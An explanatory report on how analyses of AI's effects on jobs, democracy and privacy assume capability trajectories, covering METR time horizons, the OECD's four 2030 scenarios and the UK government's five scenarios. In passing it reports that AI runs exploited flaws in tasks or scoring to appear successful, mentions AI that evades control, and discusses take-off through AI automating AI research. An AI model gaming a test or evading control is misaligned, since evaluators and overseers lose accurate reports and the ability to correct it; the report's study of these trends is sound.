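# Assumed AI capability trajectories in studies of democracy, power concentration, jobs and privacy

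## What a capability trajectory is and how to find the one an analysis assumes

A capability trajectory is the path an analyst assumes the abilities of the best AI systems will follow up to a stated date. Anyone who estimates how AI will affect jobs, elections, political power or privacy needs such an assumption, because the effects depend on what the systems can do. Some analysts state theirs at the start. If an analyst doesn't, the reader has to infer it from the examples chosen, the age of the data or the size of the predicted effect.

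### From capability to social effect

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Adoption is how widely people use the system and how much they allow it to do. Effects on employment or votes come after both. A system may be able to settle most of a company's customer complaints, but the company may only let it draft replies for a clerk to send. Whether the clerks keep their jobs then depends on whether the company wants to answer more complaints or cut its wage bill. A system that argues persuasively does not affect an election result until a campaign uses it and some voters change their minds or stay at home.

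AI can become more capable without being widely adopted or having large economic effects. The UK's Government Office for Science (2026), in *AI Scenarios 2030*, treats adoption and labour displacement (the loss of jobs, or of demand for workers, because AI does their tasks) as separate from capability, and accepts that adoption of very capable AI could be low if law, culture or restricted access stood in the way. Economists also disagree about AI's economic effects even when they agree about its capability. As InvestmentNews observed in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, two economists who both see a 20% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 may differ radically on how it would affect output or the labour force participation rate (the share of the adult population that has a job or is looking for one).

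Knowing the capability trajectory is not enough to determine the effect, but a claim about 2030 is incomplete without it. Suppose AI can do a share c of the tasks in an occupation, employers hand over a share a of those tasks, and a share d of the work handed over turns into lost jobs. The share of jobs lost is then c × a × d. To use invented numbers, if d is 50%, a tenth of the jobs are lost whether c is 25% and a is 80%, or c is 80% and a is 25%. In the first case, employers already use most of what AI can do, so the loss cannot pass 12.5% unless AI improves or more of the automated work turns into lost jobs. In the second, employers use only a quarter of what AI can do, and the loss would reach 32% if they raised that to 80%, even with no technical progress.

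If an analysis doesn't state its trajectory, it is also hard to notice when its estimates are out of date. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models could complete software tasks roughly 4 minutes long about half the time in March 2024, and tasks roughly 12 hours long at the same rate in February 2026. Papers on the effects of "current AI" from those two dates would be about very different systems.

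### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, usually without a probability. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave two in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In one, generative AI makes existing work more efficient; in the other, it directs scientific research and reshapes whole industries. He gave no date or measured level of capability for either, and said that scenarios "are not predictions of the future".

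A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that someone can later score. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best AI would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The best model measured at that point managed about 5 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, which was more than half of the doublings her median implied for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative, whereas nobody could have shown Barr to be wrong in this way.

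A conditional forecast falls between the two: it predicts an outcome assuming that a given scenario comes true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others what would happen to the US economy if AI progress were "rapid". Turning such answers into an ordinary forecast requires multiplying each by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. This works only if the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap. Barr and the Government Office for Science both expect elements of several of their scenarios to occur together, so this method does not work for their scenarios.

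A conditional forecast also needs a condition that people can recognise if it occurs. Karger and colleagues tied their scenarios to particular tasks. In the slow scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.

### Plateau, continued progress and take-off

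In a plateau, the best systems stay near their level at the time of writing. With continued progress, they keep improving at roughly the recent pace. In a take-off, progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI automates AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months. Analysts divide the range differently (the OECD uses four trajectories to 2030), and a "slow" trajectory often still includes progress. For example, even the lowest capability setting in the UK government's five scenarios puts the AI of 2030 well ahead of the AI of 2026.

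Much of the dispute about which path the world is on turns on the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff time experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve, which has roughly this form:

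p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so 12 hours becomes 3. The hours describe the difficulty of the task. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the human, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

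A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not always take the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that AI has no scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If he is right, "exponential" and "plateau" describe progress on a particular measure, and an author who uses either word should name that measure.

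Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all, or nearly all, the cognitive work humans can do, though authors set the threshold differently. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A trajectory usually describes the best systems, which may be closed, while a fraudster or a small campaign may be using an open-weight model.

### Four questions for an unstated assumption

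If an analysis doesn't state its capability trajectory, a reader can usually infer it by asking which tasks the analysis assumes AI will do unaided and by what date, whether those include physical work, and whether AI speeds up AI research.

"Unaided" needs the most care. METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI is compared with a newcomer who lacks an established employee's background. Figures from working life are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took the company's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human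 intervention. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An author who writes that AI "can do" research or office work may mean any of these levels.

The size of an effect can depend on both when the capability arrives and when the analyst measures the effect. If AI can run an accounts department in 2027, employers have three years to reorganise before an analyst measures the effect in 2030. If that capability arrives in late 2029, they have only a few months.

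Scenarios that otherwise sound alike can differ in whether AI does physical work. In the "rapid" scenario of Karger and colleagues, AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. AGI, as defined above, covers only cognitive work, so a world with AGI might still need people to lay cables and wash patients.

The answer to the question about AI research determines whether the trajectory bends upwards, and some evidence on it was available by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of data and interviews at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)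 reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. These figures suggest that some acceleration is likely, but they do not show that it will reinforce itself, as a take-off requires.

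### One sentence under different answers

Suppose an author claims that AI will replace a tenth of clerical jobs by 2030. If the author assumes a plateau in AI capabilities, the AI of 2030 will transcribe, fill in forms and draft letters about as well as today's, with a clerk checking the result. The claim is then about how fast offices will buy existing tools and reorganise around them, and the evidence for it would be purchasing records and the history of earlier office software.

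If the author expects AI to do a full week of clerical work unaided by 2027, a tenth is a strikingly low figure, and the author needs to explain what protects the other nine tenths, perhaps legal liability or customers who insist on a person. If the author expects the same capability in late 2029, the figure needs little explanation, because offices would have barely had time to act.

Clerks also greet visitors, sort post and carry files. If the AI works only through a screen, those duties may preserve a clerk's job after software has taken over the rest of it, but they would not if robots were cheap and capable. The number's usefulness for planning also depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. In a take-off, the number would still be rising steeply when it reached a tenth in 2030, so a retraining programme built for a tenth would soon be far too small. If progress has levelled off and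 employers have caught up, the same programme might be about the right size.

### How analysts justify their scenarios

The most common way to justify an assumed trajectory is to extend a trend. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because no slowdown has appeared, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason not to fit a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists. The trend therefore supports continued progress over the near term but cannot by itself rule out a later plateau.

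Small differences in pace grow large over several years. Cotra put the doubling rate for 2019 to 2025 at a little under twice a year, or about once every seven months, while Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time leads to about 3,700 hours by December 2030, nearly two years of full-time work, and a four-month doubling time leads to about 278,000 hours, or roughly 139 working years. The starting point is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and it seems less certain than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than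 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

A capability trend also depends on which tasks it measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on real research work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and part of the gap must come from comparing tidy test tasks with whatever employees hand over. METR itself has moved towards work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows the exponential continuing on some tasks while models lag on those that need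 judgement. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that AI designed for them useful. A benchmark trend is therefore good evidence about tasks like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about work in a hospital or a ministry.

Expert judgement can address questions that nobody has measured, such as whether electricity or data will run short, or how well AI handles messy work. Its past errors limit how much weight it deserves. Cotra, a specialist, started from the trend and adjusted it upwards, but the forecast was still too low. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems when they have all looked at the same few charts. Expert judgement can justify including a scenario, and can supply a rough probability if the analyst asks for one and reports the spread of answers.

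Governments often choose scenarios for their variety. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) aims for policy that is robust in an uncertain future, which requires scenarios that differ in ways that would break a weak plan. With a wide range of scenarios, analysts can say whether a policy holds up or fails across that set. The range gives them no reason to think that the middle scenario is the most likely, or that an outcome is more likely because more scenarios include it. It also cannot show how a policy would fare in a future the set omits, so a set in which AI progress never stops completely cannot test a policy against a true plateau.

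High stakes can justify studying a scenario that its author considers unlikely. Barr kept his transformative scenario, which he called more speculative, because people would gain so much if even one part of it came true. The same reasoning applies to harm, since a 2% chance of losing 500 units carries the same expected loss, 10 units, as a 50% chance of losing 20. This is a good reason to study a take-off and pay for cheap precautions, but not a reason to expect one. It also requires at least a rough probability, because otherwise any scenario could be justified by making its harm large enough. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods because it holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. But a minister who divides a fixed budget between preparing for a slowdown and preparing for a take-off is still acting on some view of the odds, even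 if it is unwritten.

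## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030 and AI progress since

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has made the most explicit public statement of AI capability trajectories. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI could develop by mid-2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The paper covers what AI could do and leaves its effects on jobs, elections and privacy to work that uses the scenarios, such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose writers also contributed to the paper. It treats adoption and public opinion mainly as influences on progress. For instance, public caution could contribute to a stall, and wide adoption could attract further investment.

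### What AI can do in 2030 under each scenario

In the Progress Stalls trajectory, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but someone has to write detailed instructions, supply the background and check the result. They still make up facts, lose track of what they are doing in long tasks and learn very little after their release. Companies keep building products around them, and more people use them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this trajectory to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

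In the Progress Slows trajectory, AI does well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. It can use a computer, browse the web and interact with other people in a limited way. Its user defines the task and reviews important decisions. Robots mostly stay in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories.

In the Progress Continues trajectory, AI progresses as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. AI completes many professional tasks that are done entirely on a computer and would take a person about a month, such as a software project. People set the goal and the limits, and the AI can decide most of the rest. It learns on the job to some extent, and robots handle some complicated work outside factories.

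In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, however long the task. It pursues broad goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots do complex work in many industries, but mostly lag behind people in roles they weren't designed for. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this path to more computing power, new breakthroughs and growing help from AI in developing AI. That help is only one of several causes here, although a take-off usually depends on it.

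### The nine indicators and the variants

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on the OECD's nine AI Capability Indicators, which AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed to compare AI with human abilities. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
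| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and know how confident to be in it. Physical manipulation means handling objects. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment, which uses all the other abilities.

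The levels are so far apart that AI could become noticeably more useful without any change in its scores. In Progress Slows, five of the nine scores stay the same, although Hobbs and colleagues assume some improvement in all five areas. The starting scores were also out of date by the time the scenarios appeared. They describe the AI of late 2024, but the text of Progress Stalls describes a plateau at the level of 2025.

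Each scenario has two variants, lettered A to H, in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the others. Variant A, "AI as a Narrow Tool", is a stall in which problem solving still rises to 3, because AI gets better at coding and mathematics but cannot apply those skills elsewhere or link tasks to reach a larger goal. Variant F, "Digital-Only AI", is Progress Continues with vision lowered to 3 and both physical scores lowered to 2. In Variant F, an accountant would face much the same AI as in Progress Continues, but a warehouse worker would face robots no better than those in a stall.

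Variant G is AGI, which Hobbs and colleagues define as a score of at least 5 on every indicator, including the physical ones. This is stricter than the usual definition, which covers only cognitive work and which the Progress Accelerates trajectory already meets. Two authors who both write "AGI by 2030" could therefore disagree about whether robots will be able to do physical work such as plumbing by then.

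### How the extrapolation works

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues express the scenarios as time horizons. For seven kinds of task, they use METR's data on the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, and on how quickly that length was doubling. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, the doubling time stays constant, and in Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The mid-2030 results for six of the seven kinds of task are as follows.

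| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month | over 1 month |
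| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over 1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over 1 month |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The starting figure for software is 2 hours and 17 minutes, which METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. (One passage of the annex gives 217 minutes, apparently by mistake.) The 24 days in Progress Continues are eight doublings of that figure, since 137 × 2⁸ is about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days.

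The annex measures these durations in 24-hour days. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take a person working 40 hours a week more than four months. The 2 days in Progress Slows are 48 hours, which is more than a working week. A reader who takes "a month" to mean a month of full-time work will therefore picture much weaker AI than the calculation implies.

The text of Progress Continues says AI does its month-long tasks "with high reliability", but the horizons in the table are for a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues' graph of the four paths for software uses an 80% success rate, at which GPT-5's horizon was only 26 minutes. Eight doublings of 26 minutes give about 111 hours, or just under three working weeks.

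The results for Progress Accelerates depend heavily on the assumed speed-up. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. With d at 7 and r at 0.9, T never exceeds 70 months, however large n becomes, so the time horizon would become infinite less than six years after the start. Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at one month because they think the measure loses its meaning beyond that. They also call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling were 30% faster than the last, they calculate, the scenario would come about in 2027. At 3% it would come about in 2034, and with no speed-up at all in 2037. The assumed speed-up can thus change the date by ten years, and nobody had measured it when they wrote.

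Hobbs and colleagues treat the extrapolation as a supplement. They relied more on published research and on interviews with experts.

### Whether the four paths deserve equal weight

Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each scenario. AI progress might stall if companies ran out of data, computing power or investors, or if training models to reason helped only with subjects such as mathematics and coding. Their reasons against a stall are that some new algorithms are likely, given how often researchers have found them, and that larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing.

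One reason to expect continued progress is the growth in computing power. Developers have more than quadrupled the computation they use to train leading models each year since 2010, and estimates cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggest they could continue at this rate until about 2030. The largest training run would then use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and might draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all data centres in the United States today. Acceleration would also require AI to speed up its own development, and the evidence on that was mixed in 2025. Programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster in trials at three large companies, but in another trial, AI made experienced developers about 20% slower at work in their own areas of expertise.

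The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. Some thought AI progress could plausibly stall, and some thought it could plausibly lead to superintelligence (AI that exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks). Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios, and they give no probabilities. They used information available up to October 2025.

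This conclusion justifies preparing for all four scenarios, but not treating them as equally likely. "Cannot be ruled out" would be true whether each had a 25% chance or the middle two had 45% each and the outer two 5% each. The paper's evidence favors some scenarios over others. The experts' descriptions of the AI they expected in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, and the two arguments against a stall suggest that a complete halt was unlikely even on what people knew in 2025. Equal weights would also depend on how many scenarios the paper includes. Merging Progress Slows and Progress Continues would raise the probability of a stall from a quarter to a third without any new evidence.

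A ministry can reasonably check a training scheme or a data-protection law against all four trajectories. But if it averages the job losses across them, it implicitly assigns each trajectory a probability.

### Time horizons since the OECD's cut-off date

In the UK government's figures, the time horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. The seven-month doubling time in the OECD's annex is much slower and would have brought the horizon to only about 40 minutes.

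A doubling time calculated from two models depends on which two the analyst picks. The 95% interval on the 12-hour estimate alone allows doubling times from 2.3 to 3.6 months. METR's fits use many models and give longer doubling times. METR (2026) revised the measure in January 2026 and put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months, compared with 165 days on its earlier set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about six and a half months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Progress has therefore sped up, though probably by less than the two-model calculation implies.

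METR published longer tasks and new results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this is far above all four OECD paths. Counting from GPT-5's measurement in August 2025, Progress Continues implies about 11 hours for November 2026, and Progress Accelerates about 12. Progress Continues would not reach 40 hours until early 2028. All four paths fall short because they start from a seven-month doubling time, which was already too long for recent models when Hobbs and colleagues used it.

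METR's estimates for the longest tasks call for caution. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, but its title says that AI's research abilities "are getting harder to measure". Cotra had pointed out in March that long tasks are scarce, and that METR more often has to guess how long a human would need for them. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours before METR corrected a statistical mistake. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, because the AI had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring.

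These problems could make the 40-hour figure much too high or too low. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human completion times would put it between about 17 and 92 hours. Even 17 hours is above the 12 hours that Progress Accelerates implies for that date, and the same error would probably have affected GPT-5's starting figure too.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, not the rate for each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gives AI work of this length needs to know which of these groups the work falls into. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, as the OECD's figures for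 mathematics and web navigation already do.

### Evidence from Epoch's index and from past forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on a single set of tasks because Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record later that month. In September 2026, an Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

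The index, which uses a broader set of tests than METR's, confirms that progress continued after October 2025. It cannot be used to place a model on the OECD's scale, because its points do not correspond to the nine indicators. High scores also don't guarantee good results at work, since the index's two top models were among those that fell short when Hong gave them real tasks.

Most people who made numerical forecasts expected slower progress than this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would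 happen within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, Hobbs and colleagues recorded a rise from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Their median estimate was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

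Todd also reports that most forecasters expected METR's horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026. It reached 3 hours in April, while the OECD's Progress Continues trajectory implied about 1 hour by then. The OECD's path for software was therefore too slow at the stricter success rate as well.

Some of Todd's errors came from giving too little weight to the faster pace since 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether that pace would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between it and the older trend, but the faster pace held. The OECD's extrapolation has the same problem for software, where Hobbs and colleagues used only the older trend.

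Economic forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. AI improved much faster than expected, but the economy as a whole changed about as little as expected, so the size of AI's economic effect is a poor guide to its capabilities.

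Todd's comparison covers a few questions from a single period of fast progress, so one mistake about the trend could explain many of the misses. It is good evidence that forecasters gave the older trend too much weight, but weaker evidence about whether today's forecasts are too low, because forecasters may have learned from the experience. Todd changed his method by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

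### The stall scenario after 2026

The Progress Stalls trajectory, as Hobbs and colleagues defined it, did not happen. They placed the plateau soon after 2025, at a time horizon of about 4.6 hours on software tasks, twice that of GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 5 hours by January 2026, a month before the OECD published the paper. In mathematics, they expected that if progress stalled, AI in 2030 would be able to solve some university-level problems, far less than AI could do in 2026.

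A plateau could still begin later. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. But a plateau that began now would start from the AI of late 2026, which has a horizon of about 40 hours for software. That is already close to the 48 hours that Progress Slows gives for mid-2030, so progress on such tasks would have to almost stop for the horizon to be only 48 hours by then. If progress fell back to one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach the 24 days of Progress Continues in early 2029, more than a year before the OECD's date.

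These comparisons apply to work whose results a computer can check. AI has done worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Of the OECD's nine indicators, the new evidence mainly concerns problem solving and perhaps metacognition. It provides little information about social interaction, vision or robots, where progress may have been much slower.

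AI progress so far partly resembles Variant A, in which AI improves at coding and mathematics and little else, although the improvement is far greater than Hobbs and colleagues imagined there. If those gains do not spread to other work, programmers could face something like Progress Continues while nurses and negotiators face something closer to a stall. A study of the whole labour market would then need more than one trajectory.

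### Why the record does not prove acceleration to 2030

Progress Accelerates requires doubling times to keep shrinking, so a single drop is not enough. If software horizons doubled about every seven months until 2023 and about every four months since, progress sped up once and then continued steadily at the new rate. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than the earlier fit's 129 days, but it lies within that fit's interval of 104 to 158 days, so the difference could be noise.

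The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The change therefore came just after the OECD's information stops. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

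In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. A simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said only that it might reach the threshold imminently.

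One doubling of the pace at one company is not enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. After tests in September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

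Progress has also been slower than in the best-known take-off scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites an estimate of 70% to 90%. At 65%, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

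Hobbs and colleagues had a similar reason to expect a slowdown. Developers were increasing the computing power used for reasoning training about tenfold a year, while the total available for training was growing only about fourfold a year. Reasoning training was therefore likely to reach the limit of available computing power around 2026. If its temporary rapid expansion was the main cause of the fast growth in time horizons since 2024, the doubling time should lengthen again, perhaps to six or seven months. If AI's help with research makes up for the slower growth in computing power, the doubling time should stay near four months or keep falling. Time horizons showed no slowdown by November 2026, but the effect of a limit reached during 2026 might not be visible until models trained in 2027 are released.

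## The UK government's five scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues described what AI might be able to do in 2030, but not the consequences. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, added those in a June 2026 report. The report gives five scenarios for 2030 that cover jobs, the market for AI, misuse and international relations as well as the technology itself. The science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also worked on the report. The office wants all departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, so its assumptions about AI could end up in plans for hospitals, courts and schools.

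### Six uncertainties and three levels of capability

The office built the scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and could turn out very differently. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| Uncertainty | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
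| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI; open-weight models lag far behind | Many compete; open-weight models are about as good as closed ones |
| Security | AI often evades control; accidents and misuse are severe and widespread | AI acts as intended; accidents and misuse are rarer and milder |
| Adoption | Regular use, but skewed to some tasks and sectors, with little autonomy | Use throughout the economy and daily life, with wide autonomy |
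| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers; many new roles appear | AI mostly replaces workers; fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains | Countries still compete but agree on standards |

Scores of 1 and 5 mark the ends of the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so criminals still misuse AI at a security score of 5, and people still use it widely at an adoption score of 1. The scores have no units, so an adoption score of 4 does not mean twice as much use as a score of 2.

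For capability the office uses only the scores 1, 3 and 5, which it presents as three trajectories.

At 1, progress has slowed. AI outperforms experts at work whose results a computer can check, such as programming and cybersecurity. In these fields, it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. It handles well-defined errands about as well as a competent assistant. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work, and sometimes have to step in.

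In scenario 3, AI progress has continued. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. Given general direction, it completes projects that would take a person a month or longer. It also carries out much of AI research, but with diminishing returns because computing power and good data are running short.

In Scenario 5, AI progress has accelerated rapidly, driven by automated AI research. AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, learns continuously and works towards goals for as long as they take. Decades of scientific advances happen within years. Robots do complex work in many industries, whereas in Scenario 3 they are still uncommon outside industrial sites.

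These levels roughly match the OECD's Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Nothing corresponds to Progress Stalls.

### What happens in each scenario

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
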